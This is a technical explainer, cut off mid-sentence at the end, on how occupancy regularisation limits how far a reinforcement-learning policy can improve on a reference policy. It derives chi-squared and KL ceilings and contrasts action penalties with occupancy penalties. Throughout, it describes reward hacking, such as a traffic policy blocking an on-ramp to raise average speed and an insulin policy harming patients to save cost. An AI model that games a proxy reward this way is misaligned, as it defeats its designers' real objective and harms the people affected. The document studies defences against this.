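# How Far Occupancy Regularisation Lets a Policy Improve on Its Reference Policy

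## Reference policies, proxy rewards and penalties on where a policy goes

Occupancy regularisation is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Designers can rarely write down a reward that captures exactly what they want, so they train on an approximation. Strong optimisation of an approximation often finds behaviour that scores well but serves the designer badly. To counter this, occupancy regularisation subtracts a penalty from the program's score. The penalty grows as the time the program spends in each situation departs further from the time a trusted program spends there. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gave the technique its theory and an algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), which is unrelated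 to the preference-tuning method with the same acronym.

The penalty keeps a program close to a trusted one, even where moving further away would be an improvement. It is therefore unclear how much better than the trusted program the result can be, and whether the penalty limits improvement as well as preventing bad behaviour.

### Return as an average over places visited

Reinforcement learning usually takes place in a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s$, the program takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting: it gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. A reward function $R$ attaches a number to every state-action pair, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.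 The return of a policy is its expected discounted reward:

$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{t \ge 0} w_t\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_t, a_t)\big], \qquad w_t = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the weights on the time steps add up to one, so the return is a weighted average of reward per step.

The occupancy measure of a policy applies the same weights to visits instead of rewards:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} w_t\; \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

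Here $\Pr_\pi$ is the probability that a program following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at time $t$. The result is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair, and the shares add up to one. Since the reward at any step depends only on the pair at that step, one can add up rewards pair by pair instead of moment by moment:

$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

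Return is the average reward under the occupancy measure, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same return under every reward function. This is why researchers constrain occupancy when the real objective is unknown.

Constraining occupancy also loses no information about the policy. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the known result that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one. Dividing the occupancy of a state-action pair by the total occupancy of the state gives the probability that the policy takes that action in that state. Their definition of occupancy omits the factor $(1-\gamma)$. But some ways of distributing time over states and actions are impossible for any policy, because the time spent in a state must equal what flows in from the starting distribution and from other states.

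In a toy example that will be useful later, a car starts on a highway on-ramp. At each step on the ramp it waits or merges with equal probability, and once on the highway it stays there. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this policy spends about 1% of its discounted time waiting on the ramp, 1% merging and 98% on the highway. A car that never merges spends 100% of its time waiting.

### Average speed in place of commute time

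The ramp comes from a benchmark in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which simulates cars merging from an on-ramp onto a highway. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, and a learned policy sets the acceleration of the rest. The designer wants short commutes without too much acceleration, and the true reward measures this. Training uses a proxy reward that replaces commute time with average speed.

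The substitution looks harmless, since congested traffic is slow. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes the version that the later work on occupancy uses. In that version, both rewards also include acceleration and the headway between cars, with identical weights, so they differ in only one of their three terms.

When Pan and colleagues trained small neural networks on the proxy, the networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. This raised average speed, because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to brake for anyone. But the people on the ramp never arrived, so average commute time kept rising for as long as the simulation ran.

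### Correlation and the threshold for hacking

What made average speed a reasonable choice in the first place? Laidlaw and colleagues answer that a designer has some ordinary pattern of behaviour in mind and picks a reward that tracks the objective under that pattern. They represent the pattern by a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (their own term is "base policy"), and they call a proxy *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, is some positive number $r$:

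$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\left[\frac{R_{\text{proxy}} - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R_{\text{proxy}})}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}\cdot\frac{R_{\text{true}} - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R_{\text{true}})}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\right] = r$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the same visits, and $r$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with the occupancy measure of the reference policy as the population. In the traffic case, the reference policy is a network trained to imitate the human-driving model, and under it higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so stopping there has little weight in the calculation. Where the reference policy never goes, the two rewards can differ by any amount without changing $r$.

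The same speed proxy can correlate differently with the true reward under another policy, so a value of $r$ means little unless we know which policy generated the data. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation on runs of their own networks, taken from early in training and from the point of highest proxy reward, and found it was negative. Their procedure differed from that of Laidlaw and colleagues, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

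The definition also covers rewards that a model learns from human judgements. If the learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the variance of the true reward, then $r$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. For example, an error of a tenth of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9, but only on that behaviour. In practice the designer does not know $r$ exactly, because computing it requires the true reward. Liu and colleagues note that it may only be possible to estimate $r$.

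Requiring a positive correlation excludes a degenerate case. If somebody trains a policy on the negative of the true reward, true reward falls, but nobody would call this exploiting a flaw in a proxy, because the training signal was never a reasonable proxy. A definition of reward hacking also needs a level of true reward below which things count as having gone wrong, since a mediocre result is not yet a hack. Laidlaw and colleagues put the level at the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for an *r*-correlated proxy ends up with

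$$J(\pi, R_{\text{true}}) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R_{\text{true}})$$

and a proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it falls below this line. The blocked ramp qualifies, because ordinary human driving does better.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply the term "reward hacking" to a single policy update that raises proxy return and lowers true return. A policy that climbs far above the reference and then loses half its gain has hacked by that standard, but not by the standard of Laidlaw and colleagues, which uses the reference policy's return as a fixed threshold. The fixed threshold makes practical sense because a designer who already has the reference policy can deploy it, so a trained policy that does worse has negative value. But the threshold is low, since a policy meets it even if it only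 matches the reference or forgoes nearly every available improvement.

### Two divergences and two penalties

A penalty for departing from the reference policy needs a measure of distance between distributions. The literature on occupancy regularisation uses two, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a) \log\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)}$$

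$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)}$$

KL divergence and chi-squared divergence are both zero when the two policies visit every pair equally often. Both are infinite when the trained policy visits any pair outside the reference policy's support, the set of pairs that the reference visits with non-zero probability. KL divergence is the average, over the trained policy's visits, of the logarithm of the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$. Chi-squared divergence is the average of the ratio itself, minus one, so it grows much faster when the trained policy moves to pairs that the reference rarely visits.

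In the toy ramp example, the car that never merges spends all its time on a state-action pair where the reference policy spends 1/101 of its time. Its KL divergence from the reference is $\log 101$, or about 4.6, and its chi-squared divergence is 100. A car that merges more promptly than the reference, nine times in ten instead of one in two, has a chi-squared divergence of about 0.008. A penalty of this kind can therefore be large for blocking the ramp and very small for merging promptly, which is the hope behind the method.

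There is also a choice of what to compare. The older practice compares the actions of the two policies in each state that the trained policy reaches. The training objective for action regularisation, in its usual KL form, is

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi, R_{\text{proxy}}) - \lambda \sum_{s} \mu_\pi(s)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $\mu_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that the trained policy spends in state $s$, whatever action it takes there. The objective for occupancy regularisation, in the form that Laidlaw and colleagues favour, is

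$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi, R_{\text{proxy}}) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})}$$

In both, the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much proxy return the policy must gain to justify a given departure from the reference policy. The objective contains a square root because Laidlaw and colleagues derive it from a lower bound on true reward that contains one. The choice of divergence is independent of the choice between actions and occupancy. Their experiments cover all the combinations, plus a variant that compares time spent in states and ignores actions.

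On the toy ramp, the two kinds of penalty disagree. The reference car waits half the time whenever it is on the ramp, so no single decision to wait is unusual, and the action penalty for never merging is only $\log 2$, about 0.7 (before multiplying by $\lambda$), against 4.6 for KL divergence on occupancy. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, an earlier workshop paper by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, had made the general point that some actions affect the state far more than their unusualness would suggest, and that comparing actions misses this. The action penalty is more convenient, because a training program can compute it directly from the two policies but has to estimate occupancy from samples.

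In the standard set-up for chatbots, the model gives one response to a prompt and the episode ends. The policy has no influence over which prompts it sees, so the ratio of occupancies equals the ratio of response probabilities, and the two divergences are equal. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a KL penalty towards the initial model is the most common way to keep a learned reward accurate in this field, but it also limits how much the policy can learn.

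### What lies between the two extremes

When $\lambda$ is very large, the penalty for departing from the reference policy outweighs any gain in proxy return, so training returns the reference policy. When $\lambda$ is very small, the penalty is negligible, and training returns the hacking policy. In the traffic experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, the weakest KL penalties left true reward between about −56,000 and −62,000, depending on what the penalty compared, and the strongest left it at about −2,100, close to the reference policy's −2,280. Opryshko and colleagues call results of this kind trivial to produce. The important questions are whether any intermediate $\lambda$ improves true reward over the reference policy, and by how much.

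Gains over the reference policy can be measured against the headroom, which is the gap in true reward between the reference policy and a policy trained directly on the true reward. In the traffic case, the policy trained on the true reward scores −930, so the headroom is 1,350. The policy trained on the proxy with no penalty scores −57,380, which is 55,100 below the reference, or about 41 times the headroom. If a training method otherwise captured the entire headroom, a roughly one in forty chance of ending up with the blocked ramp would cancel the benefit on average.

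Dividing a policy's gain by the headroom puts different environments on one scale, where 0 is the reference policy, 1 is what training on the true reward achieves, and negative values are reward hacking. Raw gains can't be compared across environments because reward units are arbitrary and some reference policies leave less room for improvement. If the reference policy is already close to the best possible, no method can improve on it much, so a small gain is not evidence against the constraint.

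This measure requires access to the true reward, so it works only in benchmarks where researchers can consult that reward but keep it out of training. Its upper end also comes from a training run and may fall short of the real optimum, so a regularised policy can score above 1. Laidlaw and colleagues give no upper end for their chatbot experiment. They used a larger reward model in place of the true reward there, and found that a policy could hack that model too with enough optimisation.

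## The largest gain possible at a given distance from the reference

Keeping a policy near its reference can put part of the headroom out of reach even if the reward used in training is perfect. For chi-squared divergence, a short calculation gives the limit. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward $R$,

$$\big|J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)\big| \;\le\; \sigma_R\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})}$$

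where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of $R$ over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. The inequality holds for the true reward as well as the proxy, and it limits losses as well as gains. Because of the square root, doubling the largest possible gain takes four times the divergence.

### Deriving the ceiling

The change in return is the change in occupancy of each pair, multiplied by its reward and summed. Both occupancy measures add up to one, so the changes add up to zero, and subtracting a constant from every reward makes no difference. Subtracting the reference policy's return, then multiplying and dividing by $\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}$, gives

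$$J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)=\sum_{s,a}\Big[\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\,\big(R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)\big)\Big]\left[\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}}\right]$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two factors' sums of squares. The squares of the left bracket sum to the variance of the reward, and those of the right bracket to the chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues use this step in their proofs, and Liu and colleagues prove the same inequality for the proxy reward.

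The two sides are equal when the brackets are proportional, that is, when the policy changes its visits to each pair by a percentage proportional to the pair's reward minus the reference average. No formula that uses only $\sigma_R$ and the divergence could give a lower ceiling for every reward. This is because the chi-squared divergence between two distributions is the largest value, over all functions, of the squared difference in means divided by the variance, a known identity that *A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch* (2023) restates.

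For a particular reward, though, the ceiling may be unreachable, because a policy cannot adjust its visits to each pair independently. Suppose the reward in the toy ramp example is 1 for each step on the highway and 0 for each step on the ramp. The car that merges nine times in ten gains 0.0087 over the reference, while the ceiling at its distance is 0.0124. To reach the ceiling, the car would have to cut its time waiting and merging by the same percentage, which it can't do because it has to merge to reach the highway.

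### The price of a rare action

The simplest case in which the ceiling is exact has one state and two actions. The better action pays 1 and the reference policy takes it with probability $p$. The other action pays 0. The reference policy's return is then $p$, and the standard deviation of its reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A policy that always takes the better action gains $1-p$, at a chi-squared divergence of

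$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p}+\frac{(1-p)^2}{1-p}=\frac{1}{p}-1$$

The standard deviation times the square root of this divergence is $1-p$, which is exactly the gain. The policy's KL divergence is $-\ln p$.

| Reference probability of the better action | Gain from always taking it | Chi-squared divergence | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 99 | 4.6 |
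| 0.1% | 0.999 | 999 | 6.9 |

The gain hardly changes over the last three rows, but at each step the chi-squared divergence grows about tenfold, while the KL divergence increases by only 2.3. If the chi-squared divergence is limited to 1, a policy can raise an action's probability from 10% to 40%, but from 1% to only about 11%.

Dropping an action moves a policy much less far from the reference than switching to a rare one. If the reference policy makes a mistake 1% of the time, a policy that never makes it has a chi-squared divergence of about 0.01, while a policy that always takes an action the reference takes 1% of the time has a divergence of 99. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes the same asymmetry: a chi-squared constraint allows a policy to drop actions but heavily penalises a large shift towards rare ones. A policy can therefore avoid the reference's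 occasional mistakes while staying close to it, and gains substantially if those mistakes greatly reduce reward, but it has to move far from the reference to make a rare good action habitual.

In the two-action case, the square-root penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues also makes the choice all or nothing. The gain and the penalty both grow in proportion to the added probability of the better action, so the trained policy always takes that action if $\lambda$ is below $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and does not move at all if $\lambda$ is above it. At $\lambda = 0.2$, a better action with a probability of 10% under the reference policy rises to 100%, while one at 1% stays there. A KL penalty produces a gradual shift instead, because it multiplies the odds of the better action by $e^{1/\lambda}$. With the same coefficient, 10% rises to 94% and 1% to 60%. Equal coefficients do not make the two penalties equally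 strong, but the difference between an all-or-nothing choice and a gradual shift remains at any coefficient. Because the reward here is correct, limiting the policy's improvement has no benefit.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, use nearly the same quantity to measure the quality of a starting language model. They average $1/p$ over prompts, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives an optimal response. For a single prompt, $1/p$ is the expected number of attempts needed to get an optimal response. It is also one more than the chi-squared divergence from the starting model of a policy that gives only optimal responses and keeps their relative frequencies unchanged.

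### What the reference policy never does

If an improvement needs a state-action pair outside the reference policy's support, the improved policy's divergence from the reference is infinite, so no finite budget or positive $\lambda$ allows it. Laidlaw and colleagues state their lower bound on true reward only for policies that stay inside the support, and they point out that if every improvement lies outside it, none of these policies can improve on the reference.

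The extreme case is a fully deterministic reference policy, for which the largest possible gain is zero, however poor the reference is. The reference takes only one action in each state it reaches, so any policy that stays within its support takes the same actions and has the same occupancy measure. A little randomness in the reference makes a gain possible in principle, but hardly in practice. A neural network that chooses among discrete actions usually gives every action some probability, but switching to an action with a probability of one in a million gives a chi-squared divergence of about a million and a KL divergence of 13.8.

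This gets worse when reaching a good region of the environment takes a sequence of unlikely choices. If it takes two choices that the reference policy makes 1% of the time each, the reference may spend only about 0.01% of its time in the region. A policy that spends half its time there then has a chi-squared divergence from the reference of about 2,500.

A designer cannot drop the support condition and keep the protection. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows this in a setting where the true reward is the proxy plus an unknown term that is acceptable on average under human demonstrations. If a strategy gives any probability to an action that the demonstrations never include, some unknown term consistent with them makes its performance arbitrarily bad. The reference provides no evidence about how good such actions are, so a guarantee that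 assumes nothing more about the reward must exclude them.

### Rewards that barely vary

The other factor in the ceiling is $\sigma_R$. If the reward is almost the same everywhere the reference policy goes, a small change in where the policy goes cannot change the average reward much. In an example from Russo, two actions succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505, and the reference policy picks each half the time. Russo studies success conditioning, which trains a policy to imitate the reference policy's successful runs. In this example, it raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, 1% of the available improvement.

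That tiny gain is still the largest possible at its distance from the reference. The standard deviation of the success probability is 0.005 and the square root of the new policy's chi-squared divergence, 0.0001, is 0.01, so the gain can be at most 0.005 × 0.01, or 0.00005. Success conditioning reaches this limit because it reweights each action in proportion to its success probability, which is the condition for equality in Cauchy–Schwarz. Russo proves more generally that, at every state, the relative improvement from changing how actions are chosen equals both the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' action distributions and the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the success probability to its mean.

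A small $\sigma_R$ can have two different causes. In Russo's example, the actions are nearly equivalent, so there is little to gain at any distance. In the two-action case with $p$ at 1%, $\sigma_R$ is only 0.1 because success is rare, but the headroom is 0.99. The largest possible gain in that case is small near the reference policy and rises to the full headroom far from it.

A large $\sigma_R$ does not prove that a large gain is possible. Commute times vary with the number of cars on the road, which adds to the standard deviation, but no policy for a merging car can exploit that variation. Russo's measure avoids this problem because it includes only the variation that comes from the choice of action.

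### The matching ceiling for KL divergence

A finite variance is enough for the chi-squared ceiling. The KL ceiling needs a stronger assumption, that the reward under the reference policy has light tails, meaning that values far from the mean are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. Formally, the reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if, for every number $t$,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\Big[e^{\,t\,(R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R))}\Big]\le \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

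Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that under this assumption

$$J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})}$$

Mroueh states the result for responses to prompts, but the argument holds for any two distributions, including occupancy measures. It starts from Donsker and Varadhan's standard inequality, which shows that $t$ times the gain is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm above. Replacing the logarithm with its bound, dividing by $t$ and choosing the $t$ that minimises the right-hand side gives the ceiling. As Mroueh notes, no training algorithm can exceed it.

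Close to the reference policy, KL divergence is about half of chi-squared divergence, so the two ceilings agree if $\sigma$ equals the standard deviation. KL divergence is never more than $\log(1+\chi^2)$, an inequality that *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) also uses, so for light-tailed rewards the chi-squared ceiling becomes far too high further from the reference.

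In best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, the gain can be well below the chi-squared ceiling. For $n = 100$ and a continuous reward, Mroueh's formulas give a chi-squared divergence of 49 and a KL divergence of 3.6. If the reward is normally distributed, the actual gain is 2.5 standard deviations, compared with a chi-squared ceiling of 7.0 and a KL ceiling of 2.7. In the two-action case, a gain of nearly ten standard deviations was possible at $p$ = 1% only because the reference policy occasionally received a reward that far above its average.

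If the error in a learned reward is heavy-tailed, limiting KL divergence from the reference does not limit the gain in proxy reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that some policies then reach arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. The existing reward models they measured appeared to have light tails.

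Both ceilings limit the gain of any policy at a given distance, but training may not find the best such policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact gain of the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. This gain can be estimated from samples of the base model alone. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-$n$ came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, stayed well below it. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the starting model often gives optimal responses, but basic policy-gradient training makes them exponentially rare before it recovers, even though average reward rises throughout. A small gain in an experiment may therefore be due to the optimiser and not the constraint.

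### References that are already good

The ceiling has no built-in knowledge of the best achievable return, so it can exceed the headroom. A corollary by Laidlaw and colleagues covers the case where the headroom is small. Suppose the reference policy's true return is within $\epsilon\,\sigma_{\text{true}}$ of the best possible. Then no policy can gain more than $\epsilon\,\sigma_{\text{true}}$, and any policy within the support falls short of the best by at most

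$$\sigma_{\text{true}}\,(\epsilon - L)$$

where $L$ is the guaranteed gain in units of $\sigma_{\text{true}}$, a lower bound on improvement computed from the proxy. As long as $L$ is not negative, a near-optimal reference produces a near-optimal policy. By the ceiling, closing a gap of $\epsilon = 0.1$ requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 0.01. It may require far more if what remains to be gained depends on something that the reference rarely does.

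### Quantilizers and a cap on the ratio itself

Jessica Taylor's earlier proposal, quantilizers, limits the same departure more strictly. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the actions of a reference distribution by the proxy and draws at random from the top fraction $q$, so it takes no action more than $1/q$ times as often as the reference does. If a hidden cost is never negative, its expected value under the quantilizer is therefore at most $1/q$ times its expected value under the reference. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a 0.1-quantilizer, which is at most ten times as costly as its reference, and adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit.

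If the top fraction is exactly $q$, a quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of $1/q - 1$ and a KL divergence of $-\ln q$, the same values as in the table. But a chi-squared limit of 9 lets a policy spend 1% of its time on an action that the reference takes one time in ten thousand, because this adds only about 1 to the divergence, whereas a cap of 10 on the ratio rules it out. With this stricter cap, the quantilizer's guarantee requires only a limit on the average hidden cost under the reference, not a correlation or variance.

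That guarantee weakens over repeated choices. Ten successive draws with $q = 0.1$ can make a whole sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as under the reference. Carey treated whole runs as single choices and compared quantilizers, in three simulated tasks, with imitating the demonstrations and directly optimising the proxy. The quantilizers beat direct optimisation on true reward in all three tasks. They did clearly better than imitation only in a task with a hopping robot, at $q = 0.01$, and somewhat worse in the other two.

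## Why a penalty on actions alone sets a different limit

Both ceilings depend on how far a policy's occupancy measure moves from the reference. Action regularisation, the more common practice, limits something else: how far the policy's choices move within each state. For KL divergence the two quantities have an exact relation. Since the occupancy of a state-action pair is the occupancy of the state times the probability of the action, the logarithm of the occupancy ratio splits in two, and averaging gives

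$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})=\sum_s\mu_\pi(s)\log\frac{\mu_\pi(s)}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s)}+\sum_s\mu_\pi(s)\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The last sum is the action penalty, before multiplication by $\lambda$. The other sum measures the change in the states reached, which the action penalty leaves out.

The omitted part is zero when the new choices don't affect later states. The full divergence is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the action penalty, because a state contains no more information about a policy than the whole history of choices that led to it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the full divergence is therefore between 1 and 100 times the action penalty. On the toy ramp, the factor is 1.6 for the car that merges promptly and 6.7 for the car that never merges.

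### Slightly less insulin

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which a policy monitors blood glucose and gives insulin. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. Their figure compares a policy trained on the proxy with the reference policy. The two policies give almost the same distribution of doses, though the trained policy is a little more likely to give slightly less. Their distributions of glucose levels are far apart, and the trained policy's typical levels are well outside the healthy range. This is because each low dose leaves glucose a little higher, and these increases add up.

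A policy can also differ greatly from the reference in its actions while barely changing the states it reaches. If the time steps are short, a pump that gave a double dose at every second step and nothing in between would leave the patient's glucose almost the same as under the reference. The action penalty would still be large, and so would a penalty on state-action occupancy, which includes it. Only a penalty on state occupancy alone would be small. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that their lower bound on true reward also holds for state occupancy alone, provided the rewards do not depend on the action.

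### A theorem against action penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no action penalty can guarantee an improvement. Their theorem covers every $f$-divergence, a family that includes KL and chi-squared, averaged over the states the trained policy visits. It also covers any strictly increasing function of this average, such as a positive multiple or a square root. For each such penalty and each correlation $r$ between 0 and 1, there is an environment with an $r$-correlated proxy in which some policy has a better penalised score than the reference but a lower true return.

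The proof uses four states, here called A to D. A run never leaves A, B or D, but a run that starts in C can either stay there or move to D. For example, suppose that $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r = 0.5$, and that at each step the reference policy leaves C with probability 1% and the trained policy with probability 2%.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Time under the reference | Time under the trained policy |
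|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| B | −1 | −1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| C | +1 | −1 | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| D | −1 | +1 | 12.5% | 16.7% |

Under the reference policy, both rewards have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. They agree three quarters of the time and are opposite the rest of the time, so their correlation is 0.5. However, they agree only in A and B, where the policy has no influence. The proxy is the opposite of the true reward in the one place where the policy's choices matter.

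The trained policy's proxy return rises by 0.083 and its true return falls by 0.083. The KL divergence between its choices and the reference's is 0.0039 in state C and zero elsewhere, which averages to 0.0003 when weighted by the time spent in each state. A KL penalty on actions would need a coefficient above 254 to outweigh the proxy gain. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and exit probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the gain is almost the same but the necessary coefficient is about 2,600. Any coefficient chosen in advance is therefore too small if the horizon is long enough. A better optimiser doesn't help, because the only way to raise proxy return in this environment is to leave C more often.

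The theorem depends on the penalty being fixed before the environment is chosen. A designer who knows the horizon can avoid this problem by raising the coefficient in proportion to the horizon. Every change of action is then penalised as if its consequences were permanent.

### The same policy under the occupancy test

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that any policy inside the reference's support gains at least $L$ in true return over the reference, in units of $\sigma_{\text{true}}$, where

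$$L=\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,R_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R_{\text{proxy}})}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})}\right)$$

The rewards in the example depend only on the state, so we only need to compare states. The shares of C and D each change by 0.0415, which gives a chi-squared divergence of $2 \times 0.0415^2 / 0.125$, or 0.0276. The square root in the formula is 0.144, so $L = 2 \times (0.083 - 0.144)$, or −0.12. The test therefore does not guarantee that the policy is an improvement.

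Maximising $L$ is the same as training with a penalty coefficient of $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is therefore the coefficient the theory recommends. Such training would also reject the policy, because the penalty of 0.144 exceeds the gain of 0.083. The penalty is 1.7 times the gain for a shift from C to D of any size, so training would reject a smaller version of the hack too. When the same square-root penalty is applied to action choices with the same coefficient, it is only 0.025, which is less than the gain, so training would accept the policy.

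Liu and colleagues derive a sharper test by finding the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. In standard deviations of the true reward, the resulting gain is at least

$$r\,G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})-G^2}$$

where $G$ is the proxy gain in standard deviations of the proxy. For the four-state example this is −0.083, exactly the loss that occurs. The true reward in the example is thus the worst one possible for this policy at a correlation of 0.5.

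The occupancy penalty avoids the loss, but it does not lead to a policy that never leaves C, which would raise true return by about 0.25. No penalty on departures from the reference can, because the proxy rewards moving in the opposite direction.

### Too loose and too tight at once

A KL penalty on actions is too tight because it needs a large coefficient to stop a hack. At equal coefficients, it is never larger than a KL penalty on state-action occupancy. In the example, however, making the hacking policy score no better than the reference takes a coefficient of 254 on action KL but only 5.8 on occupancy KL.

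Now suppose the policy also chooses between two actions in a state where it spends 10% of its time. The reference picks each action half the time, and neither action affects later states. Shifting the probabilities to 60% and 40% adds the same penalty under both measures, about 0.002 before multiplication by the coefficient. With a coefficient of 5.8, the shift is worthwhile if the better action's reward is at least 1.2 standard deviations higher than the other's. With a coefficient of 254, it has to be at least 51 standard deviations higher. An action penalty strong enough to stop the hack therefore rules out nearly every harmless improvement of this kind.

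Neither KL penalty fully stops the hack in this example. Close to the reference, KL divergence shrinks with the square of the shift while the proxy gain shrinks only in proportion to it, so for a small enough shift from C to D, the gain always exceeds the penalty. The chi-squared objective avoids this problem because it takes the square root of the divergence, which makes the penalty shrink in proportion to the shift too.

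### When a language model gives one response

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for chatbots trained on single responses, action and occupancy divergences are equal for every *f*-divergence, so only the choice of divergence matters in that setting.

One can also treat each token, the word or fragment of a word that a model generates at one step, as a separate action. A second lemma shows that the KL divergences still agree up to a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which the coefficient can absorb. The lemma assumes a deterministic environment in which only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Text generation meets this condition because the state is the text so far, which includes every earlier token. This puts text at the upper end of the range between 1 and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

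The lemma does not extend to chi-squared divergence, which compounds over successive choices instead of adding. If each of 100 independent tokens has a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 from the reference, the token values add up to 10, but the divergence for the whole response is about 13,800. A token-by-token penalty that uses chi-squared instead of KL is therefore much weaker than a penalty on the chi-squared divergence of complete responses.

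### Rare outputs with enormous scores

KL and chi-squared differ most on outputs that the reference almost never produces. If a model gives 1% of its responses in a form that the reference produces once in a million responses, its KL divergence from the reference is 0.08, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100.

This weakness of KL lies behind the result of Kwa and colleagues on heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of exceeding a score $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. Their construction raises the probability of scores above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score, however large $t$ is. The KL divergence is roughly

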